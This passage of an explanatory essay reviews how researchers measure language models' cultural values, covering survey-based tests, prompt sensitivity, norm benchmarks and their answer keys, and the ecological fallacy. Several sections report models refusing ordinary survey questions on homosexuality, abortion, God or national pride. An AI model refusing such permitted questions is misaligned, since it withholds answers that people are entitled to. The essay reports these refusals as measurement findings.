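In Portuguese, all nine models were closer to American values than to local ones, but in Danish only one was, and in Dutch none were. In English, all nine were closer to the United States than to other English-speaking countries. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that Danish and Dutch texts come mostly from one country each and so give a model a more uniform picture of that country's values. However, their preprint seven months earlier had found nearly the opposite, with five of six models favouring American values in Dutch and none in Portuguese. The preprint covered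 two of the three model families and used an older model to label the replies. The published version is more trustworthy because the researchers checked its labels against 200 of their own, but such a large reversal makes their explanation hard to rely on.

The overall match was also modest, with the highest correlations between a model and a population around 0.7. The countries in the study mostly correlated with each other at between 0.7 and 0.95. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures use different formulas, but it suggests that answers from people in another of these countries would often predict Danish opinion better than answers from a model asked in Danish.

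Newer studies also find that fluency in a language isn't enough for cultural competence. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) found that one model's moral judgements changed with the language of the prompt but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions sourced from 11 language groups and found that models that performed well across languages could still be weak on local facts.

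### When the answers depend on the format

A mismatch between a model's answers and a survey's results doesn't always reveal the model's values. The model's answers may depend on incidental details of the questionnaire's format. Or the questionnaire may work, but the survey may be the wrong reference. Better prompting can help only with the first problem.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for unstable answers. For 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, they reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than countries typically differ (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

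The choice of questions matters too. Khan and colleagues had the models answer VSM 2013 for 65 countries and sorted the countries into groups by their scores. When they used only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance. The same was true of the human scores, so this is a problem with short tests in general. If a model matches a country on a few questions, we can't assume it would match on others.

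They also re-examined a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The original test forced the model to choose between countries. When a neutral option was added, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the test largely produced the bias. But the neutral answers may not rule out a bias, since a person who claims to have no preference may still lean one way when forced to decide. Some real decisions do force a choice.

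Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, put the ten map questions to five models in four formats: the usual options, those options reversed, an instruction to take a clear stance in the model's own words, and an invitation to respond freely. In one example, GPT-4o, answering as a German man, rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10. With the scale reversed, it answered 8, equivalent to 3 on the original scale. Answering in English as a Bangladeshi, it matched the survey on eight of the ten questions with the usual options and on four with the options reversed.

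Kabir and colleagues also argue that models match people better when they can answer freely, but their evidence is thin. In English, using the score that gives partial credit for near misses, one of the two open formats scored highest in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. Chance alone would produce seven or eight, since half the formats were open. For all five models, the Bengali scores listed for the last three formats are identical to the English scores for the first three, which looks like a copying error, so the Bengali results can't resolve the question.

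The free answers did show refusals that multiple choice hides. Models speaking as Germans or Americans sometimes declined to take a position on God or abortion, calling it a private matter, but models speaking as Bangladeshis or Filipinos never did. Kabir and colleagues think this accurately reflects societies that prize individual autonomy. The refusals could also come from the models' ordinary caution, which a Bangladeshi persona suppresses. Comparing the models' refusal rates with those of real Germans and Americans on the same questions would help decide between these explanations.

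### A test of newer models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with 12 models, from small open ones to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied the prompt's wording and tone (neutral, friendly or combative). For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between prompts, then divided the sum by the variation between models. A ratio above 1 means this noise is larger than the differences between models.

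The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations for which it could be calculated, and for six of GPT-4o's ten questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, but moved another model by only 0.1.

This ratio shows whether a test can tell models apart from each other. A test that can't may still be able to tell them apart from a country. Suppose every model answers 3 or 4 out of 10 on some question, and a country's average is 9 (the figures are invented). One point of noise would hide the differences between the models, but all of them would still be far from the country. So a high ratio doesn't undermine the broad finding of a Western lean, which the study reproduced. All ten models that could be placed on the map, including four Chinese ones, landed on the self-expression side. Their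 precise positions look unreliable, though. If tone can move a model by one or two units, GPT-4o's distance of 0.20 from Finland means little, but its distance of 4.10 from Jordan is harder to explain by tone.

The remaining two models had no position because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish countries on the map. Wightman and colleagues report refusals in more recent models too. On questions from a European survey, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer about 21 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 5 per cent.

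### What defenders of surveys can say

The format of a survey also affects people's answers, and nobody concludes from this that people have no values. But survey researchers have long studied these biases in people, and models don't simply share them. In an experiment with 2,578 pairs of questions, *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* found that none of nine models matched the human pattern on all five biases tested. The usual corrections for human respondents may therefore not work for models.

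*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024) gave each of four models a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic values ten times and reported good reliability and validity. But repeating the questionnaire shows whether a model is consistent under one set of conditions, while Khan's results came from changing the conditions.

Rystrøm and colleagues answer Khan more directly. They combine hundreds of responses to varied prompts, compare whole distributions, and adjust statistically for each model's consistency. This should remove much of the random noise, but not a systematic shift like the one Nguyen and Ahmad found, where friendly and combative prompts both pushed models, on average, towards self-expression and secular values. Averaging also can't show which tone reveals a model's real position, or whether the model has one.

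Khan and colleagues themselves say that survey-based tests are not "fundamentally invalid". They want researchers to register their methods in advance and to have others look for ways the results could fail. Nguyen and Ahmad would also report the uncertainty around each position and exclude questions whose noise ratio is above 1. That cutoff would remove four of the ten questions for a typical model in their data.

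### When the survey is the wrong reference

Even a model that gives stable answers could be graded against the wrong standard. Kabir and colleagues told their models to answer as a married, highly educated, upper-middle-class man of 52, but graded the answers against those of the whole country. A model that accurately reproduced how such men differ from their compatriots would have scored lower for doing so.

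Survey answers also go out of date. Tao and colleagues averaged surveys from as far back as 2005, and Nguyen and Ahmad point out that a model could pass every check for stability and still resemble no present-day population. Wightman and colleagues add that the World Values Survey has been public for so long that models have probably memorised its questions and results. A model may therefore score well because it has already seen the answers.

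People in different countries may also understand the same question differently, in which case equal percentages don't mean equal opinions. Wightman and colleagues cite José Alemán and Dwayne Woods, who warned in 2016 that value scales from the World Values Survey are not properly comparable outside rich, post-industrial democracies. Models already seem to match those democracies best, so the survey is least reliable as a reference for the countries where researchers most need one.

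Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey instead, with 50,116 respondents interviewed in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel. Earlier studies had found its short values questionnaire more comparable across countries, though the survey covers a much narrower range of cultures. Wightman's team asked ten commercial models 47 questions, 20 times each, and compared the replies with every respondent's answers. The models' replies were closer to the answers of people who were richer, better educated and from more Western countries.

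A respondent's country predicted this closeness about as well as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and personal characteristics together predicted it substantially better than either did alone. Grouping people by country is therefore useful, as Akaliyski and other defenders of the concept of national culture maintain, but a national reference hides differences that are about as important. A model's answers can move closer to a country's average by moving closer to those of its graduates, and a test that compares only countries would count that as progress for everyone.

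Even a recent, comparable and detailed survey can serve as a reference only for the questions it contains, and none of the ten map questions is about correcting a coworker.

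## Who writes the answer key for tests of everyday norms?

Researchers who test models on everyday manners can't get the answers from the large values surveys, so they usually start with a written guide to a country's customs, or with people who grew up there. The norm can change a little at each step as people turn this material into questions, decide which answers are right, and ideally have someone else check them.

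### From a guide to a label

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story, Michael has dinner at his friend Tom's and finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed it. In the hardest version of the test, the prompt gives only the country, Egypt, and the model must decide whether Michael's behaviour is acceptable; the answer key marks it as unacceptable.

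The norm comes from the Cultural Atlas, a website that Australian organisations created to teach Australians about other cultures. Its writers interview people from each community, then have community experts, religious leaders and academics check the results. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas describes only each country's dominant customs and leaves out differences between regions and classes.

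GPT-4 did most of the remaining work. From the Atlas's text it wrote a rule of thumb (it is correct to leave a little food, as a sign of abundance and appreciation), a broader value behind the rule, and a story in which someone follows or breaks it. Its instructions were to describe actions that are appropriate in the country but inappropriate in other cultures, so the benchmark favours customs that set countries apart. The suggested openings for the rules, such as "It is okay to" and "One must", differ a good deal in strength. The rule that it is correct to leave a little food doesn't imply that clearing the plate is unacceptable, but the benchmark labels it unacceptable.

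GPT-4 then checked the stories against the rules in three rounds and rewrote those that didn't fit. Two further checks, also using GPT-4, removed 93 items.

Crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India reviewed only 300 of the items, with three people on each. They confirmed that the rule matched the Atlas and that the label followed from the rule. A reviewer in Mexico could confirm both for the story about Michael without knowing anything about Egypt.

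People from the country concerned answered only 36 items, twelve each for India, China and South Korea, with three graduate students per country. Overall, their majority vote matched the key 91.6 per cent of the time. The Korean students agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but their majority vote matched only 60 per cent of the labels that called something unacceptable. This could be chance, since it involves only a handful of items, but when local people agree with each other and not with the key, the key is probably wrong. The other 72 countries had no such check. Rao and colleagues don't report removing any item because people disagreed with its label.

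About a third of the stories are labeled "neutral", meaning that they neither follow nor break a norm. In one, for Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to another friend who turns up unexpectedly. The story's rule is about complimenting the food, so "neutral" makes sense to someone who has read the rule. "Yes, that's acceptable" seems a good answer to someone who knows only that the country is Mexico, but it is wrong according to the key.

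### Asking people who grew up there

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *CulturalBench* from situations in annotators' own lives rather than from a guide. One example was Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned each situation into a multiple-choice question, which the annotator could edit, test on a model and make harder. The team had used a similar method for *CulturalTeaming* (2024), where 45 annotators in one-hour workshops produced a first version with 252 questions.

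For the full benchmark, the researchers chose five verifiers for each of 45 countries and regions, based on nationality and where they had lived before the age of 18. They put more than 3,000 questions to these verifiers, who could select several answers, say that none was right, or say that they didn't know. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five verifiers agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions.

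People from the region therefore checked every question in CulturalBench, which is a great improvement on 36 items. But under the vote, disagreement counts as a fault in the question. Suppose again that 70 Koreans in 100 would wait for a private moment to correct a coworker and 30 would speak up. If five Koreans chosen at random each pick one answer, there is about a 53 per cent chance that at least four pick waiting and about a 3 per cent chance that at least four pick speaking up. So the question is slightly more likely than not to enter the benchmark with a single right answer, which is occasionally the minority's. Otherwise the question is left out, and either way the benchmark does not record that Koreans are divided.

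The 142 questions with more than one right answer don't solve this problem, because they cover cases where people agree that several answers are normal. At least four verifiers accepted each right answer, as they might accept both answers if asked whether Chinese people use chopsticks or spoons. The models of the time did much worse on these questions, averaging 20.9 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent on questions with one right answer. People's scores on the two types differed by only 6.1 points.

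Some questions about the United Kingdom failed the vote because most verifiers said they didn't know the answer, as people in England might if asked about a Welsh custom. Chiu and colleagues sent these questions to people living in Wales, and did something similar for groups in the United States. Their recruitment platform didn't let them select people this narrowly in most other countries, so questions about local customs there were less likely to be kept. For some places, such as Bangladesh, the platform had fewer than 30 active annotators in total.

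### A separate key for each patient

*CCBench* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) has a separate answer key for each of its 60 fictional patients, so that patients from the same culture can follow different norms. Ten patients come from each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). The norms come from health profiles by Mosaica, one of the organisations behind the Cultural Atlas.

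Google's Gemini condensed each profile into 13 to 20 norms and linked each norm to one or more values. The researchers checked the list by hand. For each patient, a random draw decides which values the patient holds. One Afghan norm, leaving medical decisions to a husband or father, is linked to family duty and religious adherence. A patient who holds both values follows the norm, and a patient who holds neither avoids it. If the patient holds only one, the norm counts as neutral and doesn't affect the grade.

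This lets members of one culture differ, but the differences come from random draws, not from observing Afghans. The links to values also tie norms together in odd ways. In the Chinese profile, treating illness with "hot" and "cold" foods and avoiding appointments on the 4th, 14th and 24th of the month both depend only on a belief in balance. No Chinese patient in the benchmark can therefore follow one norm without the other, though plenty of real people presumably do.

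GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five models tested, wrote 18 conversations for each patient, in which the patient's habits come up but the patient never names a culture. The model being tested read these conversations and answered a real question from a health forum. For each norm that the patient follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation and checked whether the reply satisfied it. If the patient fasts during Ramadan, for example, a reply passes if it says to take the medicine after the evening meal and fails if it says to take it at the usual times.

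When given the conversations, it satisfied 51.7 per cent of the recommendations about norms that patients avoid, but only 6.5 per cent of those about norms they follow. Without the conversations, it still satisfied 47.3 per cent of the recommendations about avoided norms, because a generic answer usually leaves the custom out. Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that models start from Western assumptions and rarely adapt. They may well be right, but the checklist is also very demanding, and a good doctor might not do much better. The average Chinese patient follows or avoids nearly 16 norms, and a single reply is supposed to take account of them all. Even when the prompt stated the patient's norms, GPT-5.2 satisfied only 22.2 per cent of the recommendations for norms that patients follow.

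A doctor would want to change some of the norms, such as stopping prescribed medicine as soon as the symptoms ease. Knowing that a patient may do this is useful, but what to say about it is a medical and partly ethical question. Here GPT-5.2 set the answer. The researchers say they reviewed the checklist evaluations by hand, but mention no clinicians or members of the six cultures among the reviewers.

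Varadarajan and colleagues tested the grading on 50 replies. Two people agreed with each other on 74 per cent of them, and GPT-5.2's grades matched one person's on 64 per cent and the other's on 62 per cent. The researchers call this moderate-to-high agreement, but the percentages mean little unless we know how often each judge approved a reply. If both people had rejected 70 per cent of the replies, a model that rejected every reply would have matched each of them 70 per cent of the time.

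### How a norm becomes a verdict

*The Culture Within* gives detailed rules for grading a reply against a written norm. The rules are part of CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 scenarios that DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated from the Cultural Atlas. In one scenario, which is close to the case in Seoul, a colleague in Thailand has just presented a project plan with several errors, and the model has to say how a person should give feedback. The documented norm is that people generally avoid criticising others directly.

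Two language models compare each reply with the norm and label it aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. The rules forbid them to use their own knowledge of the country or to check whether the norm is true. The table applies these rules to four invented replies.

| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| Ask questions about the weak parts of the plan, so that your colleague notices the errors. | Aligned |
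| You could hint at the errors, but stating them directly is just as acceptable. | Partially aligned |
| Watch how other people there give feedback before you decide. | Partially aligned |
| It's a misconception that people there avoid direct criticism. List the errors openly. | Misaligned |

A reply that rejects the documented norm as false and advises the opposite counts as misaligned. This is fair if the norm is accurate, but the reply would get the same label if the norm were out of date or didn't hold in that kind of office.

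The main score counts only aligned replies, so a reply that lays out both options or advises the user to find out more first scores the same as one that gets the country wrong. Dev and colleagues, by contrast, want a model to ask for context before it says how to disagree with a boss. Under the scoring rules, a reply can still mention that individuals vary without losing marks, provided it recommends the documented behaviour, and it can lose marks for turning "often" into "always".

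Three people also labelled a sample of 65 replies, and their labels matched each judge's about 86 per cent of the time. Like the judges, they could see the documented norm, so the agreement shows that the judges apply the key much as people would. It provides no evidence that the key is right about Thailand.

The main experiment in *The Culture Within* depends on the answer key being right. When the prompt named the country but stated the opposite of the documented norm, the share of aligned replies fell from 58–75 per cent, depending on the model, to 16–43 per cent. After the researchers trained the models to correct such claims, the share rose to 85–93 per cent. This training protects users from misinformation where the Atlas is accurate, but the researchers acknowledge that where it is wrong, the trained models will correct people who are describing their own community accurately.

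An error in the Atlas could also spread through several tests. NormAd and CultureLens both draw on it, CCBench relies on one of the organisations behind it, and PACT, a later test of advice, reuses items from NormAd. Good scores on all four are therefore not independent evidence of a model's cultural competence.

### Does the group have one answer key?

A kappa score or a vote among five people shows how much people agree, but not why they disagree. Some of them may not know the custom, or the group may have two customs. In 1986 the anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder published cultural consensus theory, a method for telling these cases apart. It treats the group's shared answers as an unknown answer key and estimates both the key and each person's knowledge of it from the pattern of agreement.

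In the theory, a person's competence, *D*, is the probability that they know the group's answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess at random among the *L* options. They therefore give the group's answer with probability

*D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*.

With a competence of 0.7 and four options, this is 0.7 + 0.3/4, or 0.775.

Two people are certain to agree on a question if both know the answer. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree one time in *L*. If their competences are *D*₁ and *D*₂, they agree with probability

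*D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*.

If two people have competences of 0.7 and 0.8, the product of their competences is 0.56. With four options, they should agree 0.56 + 0.44/4 = 0.67, or 67 per cent, of the time.

Researchers can also work backwards. They observe how often people agree, and solve the formula for the product of the competences. With three people, that is enough to find each person's competence. Suppose the third person has a competence of 0.6, which the researchers don't know:

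| Pair | Observed agreement | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 67% | 0.56 |
| First and third | 56.5% | 0.42 |
| Second and third | 61% | 0.48 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.42/0.48, or 0.49. The square root of that, 0.7, is the first person's competence. The researchers can calculate this without an answer key, then estimate the key by giving more weight to the answers of people who know more.

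This method assumes there is only one key. If so, one number per person should account for the whole table of products, apart from chance variation. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which Hofstede applied to questions and they apply to people. It produces a series of eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each successive set of numbers accounts for. By convention, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and nobody should have a negative competence.

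If the check fails, the group has no single answer key for those questions. Its members may be split into two camps, or they may have no shared view at all. Using the majority's answer as the whole group's ground truth in a benchmark is then a mistake.

Suppose that ten people answer questions with four options. They form two camps of five, and the camps' answer keys differ on half of the questions. Each person has a competence of 0.8 on their own camp's key. On average, two people agree about 55 per cent of the time. Ten people who shared one key but had a competence of only 0.63 would agree equally often, so average agreement doesn't distinguish the two cases. The eigenvalues do, because with two camps the first is only about twice the second, and the check fails.

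The check is less reliable when one camp is small. If the same ten people split eight to two, the first eigenvalue is more than four times the second, and the group passes. The two people in the minority then get competence scores of about 0.3, although they know their own norms as well as the other eight know theirs. A group that passes may therefore still contain people with different norms, so it is worth finding out who the low scorers are.

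None of the four benchmarks reports this check, and it seems rare in AI testing generally. Chiu and colleagues have nearly the right data, because each region had five verifiers. They could treat each option as a separate true-or-false question and compare the verifiers' answers. They would have to include the questions they discarded, since they kept the rest only because people agreed on them.

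If each verifier picked one answer, either a competence of about 0.6 on a shared key or real divisions within the regions would be enough to explain why over 40 per cent of the questions were discarded. The check could help to separate these explanations, though five people are too few to distinguish a small minority from one verifier who doesn't know much.

### Three objections to these tests

Naitian Zhou, David Bamman and Isaac Bleaman want more than a better-checked answer key. Their 2025 position paper, *Culture Is Not Trivia*, discusses three familiar faults of cultural benchmarks, which treat countries as uniform, cover mostly well-represented cultures, and don't change as cultures do. They attribute these faults to the lack of a theory of culture, and propose borrowing one from sociocultural linguistics, the study of how people use language to create identities and social meaning.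 They also think much of this research would be better described as localisation, which means adapting a product for a particular market.

Still, a model needs to know some facts about a culture before it can use them well. In *The Culture Within*, models that could give the documented answer from the country's name alone had more than three times the odds of resisting a false claim about the norm. But even when they knew the answer, the three models resisted only 24 to 52 per cent of the false claims, so Zhou and colleagues are right that knowing the facts isn't enough.

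Given this objection, benchmark builders should say which people, place and year each norm comes from, and ask the questions again every few years. They should also test whether models apply the norms they can identify. In the same study, models given only the country's name picked the documented behaviour from two options 76 to 87 per cent of the time, but recommended it in open-ended answers only 58 to 75 per cent of the time.

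Juhyun Oh and colleagues argue in *Culture is Everywhere* that every test rests on cultural assumptions, even tests that seem unrelated to culture. In the story about the clean plate, for example, GPT-4 had instructions to leave out nationality and place, and it named the two Egyptian diners Michael and Tom. An Egyptian might reasonably wonder whether Tom follows Egyptian customs.

Chiu and colleagues held language constant by writing all their questions in English, so that a model's poor Bengali wouldn't look like ignorance of Bangladesh. This makes the regions easier to compare, but the scores measure only what a model knows when asked in English. A Bangladeshi who writes in Bengali may get worse answers.

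Builders who accept Oh's point should have local people review every part of a test item, including the names, setting, wrong options and answer. They should also ask people what they want to use a model for before deciding what to test. Oh and colleagues recommend involving communities in the design from the start.

Daniel Mwesigwa's *Against 'Softmaxing' Culture*, also from 2025, uses "softmaxing" to describe how AI averages out cultural differences. The term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The paper proposes that evaluators start by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?" CCBench largely leaves this question unaddressed, because GPT-5.2 picked health questions that it rated as relevant to over 90 per cent of the norms.

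An answer key for when culture matters is harder to write than one for what people do, because the answer depends on who is involved and what is at stake. But it is possible, and NormAd attempts it with its neutral stories, which work better when the prompt includes the rule of thumb. With the rule included, the best models of the time labelled only 42 per cent of these stories correctly, while two graduate students labelled 98 per cent correctly. Models evidently had trouble noticing that a norm was irrelevant, and a test can measure that difficulty.

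A builder could therefore include questions where custom should make little difference, and mark down replies that dwell on it. For the office in Seoul, one question might be about a junior colleague whose slides are badly organised, and another about one who is about to email customers' bank details to the wrong address. The Korean norm of gentle suggestion is relevant to the first question, but in the second the user should simply stop the email.

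## Does a country's norm settle what to tell one person?

Suppose a benchmark had a perfect answer key for Korea, and most people in Korean offices did prefer gentle suggestion to direct criticism. The user in Seoul, who might not be Korean herself, would still be dealing with one coworker in one office. If a model turns the norm directly into advice, it applies a generalization about Korean offices to two people who may not fit it.

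### Patterns that vanish inside a country

That assumption can fail even when the facts about the country are right. The table gives invented scores, from 1 to 10, for four people in each of three countries. The first score is how readily the person defers to their boss, and the second is how strongly they prefer hints to blunt criticism.

| Country | Four people (deference, hints) | Average |
|---|---|---|
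| A | (2, 2), (2, 6), (6, 2), (6, 6) | (4, 4) |
| B | (3, 3), (3, 7), (7, 3), (7, 7) | (5, 5) |
| C | (4, 4), (4, 8), (8, 4), (8, 8) | (6, 6) |

The country averages for deference and hints rise together, with a correlation of 1, but within each country the correlation is 0. In country C, the two most deferential people score 8 and 4 for hints, and so do the two least deferential. Across all 12 people, the correlation is only 0.14.

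Concluding from country averages alone that deferential people like hints is an ecological fallacy. A model would make this error if a user in country C mentioned that she never argues with her boss and it inferred that she would want her own mistakes pointed out gently.

The averages still have some use for guessing about individuals. If nothing else is known about two people picked at random, one from country C and one from country A, it is reasonable to guess that the person from C likes hints more, but that guess will be wrong one time in four.

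Real data can show the same pattern. *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* (Brewer and Venaik, 2014) describes what the sociologist William Robinson found in 1950 when he analyzed American census data. The correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.95 across nine regions and 0.77 across states, but the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 among individuals.

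Hofstede's survey is another example. Answers to the three questions behind his original power distance scores had an average correlation (ignoring signs) of about 0.50 across countries but about 0.05 across individuals. An employee's fear of disagreeing barely predicted whether that employee described the manager as autocratic.

Brewer and Venaik believe that researchers often commit the fallacy, though they don't estimate a rate. They searched five leading business journals and chose the latest article in each that clearly committed it. These examples show that the mistake gets past good reviewers, but not how common it is. One of the five, a study of management in Japan and the United States, inferred from Japan's power distance score that Japanese managers are more open to orders from their superiors. It is easy to draw this kind of inference from Hofstede's definitions because they describe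 what people feel or expect.

Brewer and Venaik conclude that management researchers should stop using the national scores. That seems too strong for research that only compares countries, but their argument is hard to rebut when the scores are used to advise one person.

### How much do countries differ?

People's values vary much more within countries than between them. In a comparison of 59 countries from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, the respondent's country accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in answers about sexuality, 26 per cent in answers about religion and 9 per cent in answers about science and technology. It did not account for more than half of the variation on any question.

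Taras, Steel and Kirkman reached a similar result for the kind of values Hofstede studied in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016). They combined 558 studies and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in these values was within countries. They suggested that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, or of rich and poor, than of the cultures of countries.

If differences between countries account for 20 per cent of the variation in people's values, knowing where someone lives reduces the typical error in guessing that person's values by only about 11 per cent. The error is proportional to the square root of the variation that remains, and the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89.

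Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three sets of surveys, the largest with 84,887 respondents in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for a culture's shared outlook. In Schwartz's theory, conformity means holding back from actions that would upset others or break social expectations, which makes it the value closest to the coworker problem.

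These results are about values, and norms can be far more uniform. People who disagree about religion, ambition and obedience may all take their shoes off when they enter a home. The large variation in values within countries is a good reason to distrust a model that infers a person's values from their nationality, but it doesn't prove that people in a country disagree about any particular custom.

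### Are nations the right groups?

The accounting scholar Rachel Baskerville objected in 2003 that Hofstede had treated nations as cultures, when a nation may contain several cultures and a culture may cross borders. Brewer and Venaik add that anthropologists don't recognise national culture as a concept. Hofstede had already conceded that nations were not the best units for studying culture, but said they were usually the only ones available for comparison.

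Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues offer a bolder defence in *On “Nationology”* (2021), arguing that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are irrelevant. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that keeps its members and subcultures in orbit around a central tendency. When they averaged people's values by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation. According to Welzel (2021), in *Nationology*, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained negligibly more than nations already did.

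This is compatible with the finding that most variation lies within countries. Suppose that 20 units of variation lie between countries and 80 between individuals in the same country, and that towns in a country don't differ. Averaging 100 people per town divides the 80 by 100, leaving 0.8. Differences between countries then account for 20 of the remaining 20.8 units, or 96 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before averaging.

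Akaliyski and colleagues call this the "miracle of aggregation", because averaging removes random noise. The result is good evidence against Baskerville's objection, at least for the values in the survey, because averaging within towns would have preserved any real cultural differences between towns in the same country. But averaging also removes people's considered disagreements, and a chatbot advises individual people.

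The defenders of national culture seem to accept this limit. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, separate Hofstede's tradition, which compares societies, from research on how culture shapes individual minds. On that view, even an accurate country score may be weak evidence about the user in Seoul.

### What models do when norm and preference conflict

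PACT, a benchmark by Borah and colleagues, tests the conflict between a country's norm and a person's preference. Each item has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country supplies the norm. In one item, someone from Niger has finished a meal in an American restaurant and can either tip 15 to 20 per cent or round the bill to the nearest dollar. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference, so it can't suggest a compromise or ask a question.

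The benchmark takes its norms from NormAd and from CultureAtlas, a dataset based on Wikipedia (not the Cultural Atlas website). GPT-4o invented the preferences. Four people checked a sample of 200 and judged 96 per cent of the preferences in it plausible. The benchmark has 6,640 scenarios, and varying the characters' ages, genders and countries turns these into 318,720 items.

Each conflict comes in three configurations. The table shows how often models allowed the preference in each. The Llama figures cover NormAd items, and the DeepSeek figures cover CultureAtlas items.

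| Who wants what | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek 7B | Average of larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor wants the preference, receiver wants the norm | 35.4% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Actor wants the norm, receiver wants the preference | 37.2% | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| Both want the preference | 75.0% | 61.0% | 26.2% |

Models were most flexible when both people wanted the same thing, which makes sense. Yet the larger models recommended the norm about three times in four when neither person wanted it. Unless other people are watching or the norm is religious, it is hard to see whom this advice serves. In the middle row, "allowing the preference" means that the actor gives up what they want to do to suit the receiver.

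Borah and colleagues describe Llama and GPT as the models most likely to allow preferences; Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen as mostly following norms; and OLMo as mixed. But this ranking changed when the researchers asked the models what they would personally do in 63 of the scenarios, a question included for comparison with human answers. This time the prompt described the scene and the two choices but not the cultural expectation. The table shows how often each model chose the preference.

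| Model | PACT items from CultureAtlas | PACT items from NormAd | "What would you personally do?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 45% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 28% | 14% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24% | 2% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 1% | 43% |

Mistral almost never allowed the preference when the prompt stated the norm, but chose it 43 per cent of the time when asked what it would do itself. It may have appeared to respect the culture only because the prompt stated the norm. The order of the options also affected the answers. In a separate check, OLMo chose the norm 42 per cent of the time when it was option A and 88 per cent when it was option B. GPT's two identical figures may be a copying error, since another table in the study lists GPT at 37 per cent. The models are also small and far weaker than the best available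 in 2026, although larger versions of five of them showed the same broad pattern across the three configurations.

Country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for age and 0.7 per cent for gender. Models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in most of Asia and the Middle East. Llama was most permissive about Australia and least permissive about Bangladesh, so a user in Dhaka may get more pressure to conform than a user in Sydney. These differences could come from stereotypes or from the norms in the benchmark, which may be about religion in one country and tipping in another. PACT can't be used to separate these explanations, because each country has its own scenarios.

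How much a preference mattered to the person made almost no difference to whether the models allowed it, though a good adviser would surely treat an allergy differently from a dislike of waiting. On average, the models allowed 23.5 per cent of preferences that involved serious concerns such as health, safety or privacy, and 24.4 per cent of those that were about convenience.

### People disagree most about home

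Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to judge seven scenarios each from the same set of 63. Some scenarios were set in the participant's own country and others in near or distant ones. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

Agreement here means the share of people who chose the more popular option. It was 80 to 81 per cent for scenarios in the participants' own country, 89 to 91 for nearby countries and 88 to 89 for distant ones. Borah and colleagues point out that people tend to notice more variety in their own group than in others.

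Another, simpler explanation is that the instructions told participants which choice followed the local expectation. Someone who knew nothing about Nepal could just pick that one, while a person judging their own country could compare the label with experience. In 31 per cent of answers about their own country, participants rejected the label and said that most people would consider the other option appropriate. The scenarios came from NormAd, so this is further evidence that its answer key is contested, or wrong, in places where local people never checked it.

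Actual agreement may be lower than 80 per cent. Percentages for single scenarios, such as 20 and 66.7, imply that some groups had only five or six people, and small groups tend to show more agreement than the populations they are drawn from. Five people drawn from an evenly divided population will show 69 per cent agreement on average.

The study also shows how badly a country's score can predict what its people choose. Hofstede's individualism scores are 91 for the United States and 38 for Brazil, yet the Americans chose the personal preference for themselves in only 23 per cent of cases, and the Brazilians in 42 per cent. Predicting these participants' choices from the scores would have put the two countries in the wrong order, though five countries and an online sample can't establish a general rule.

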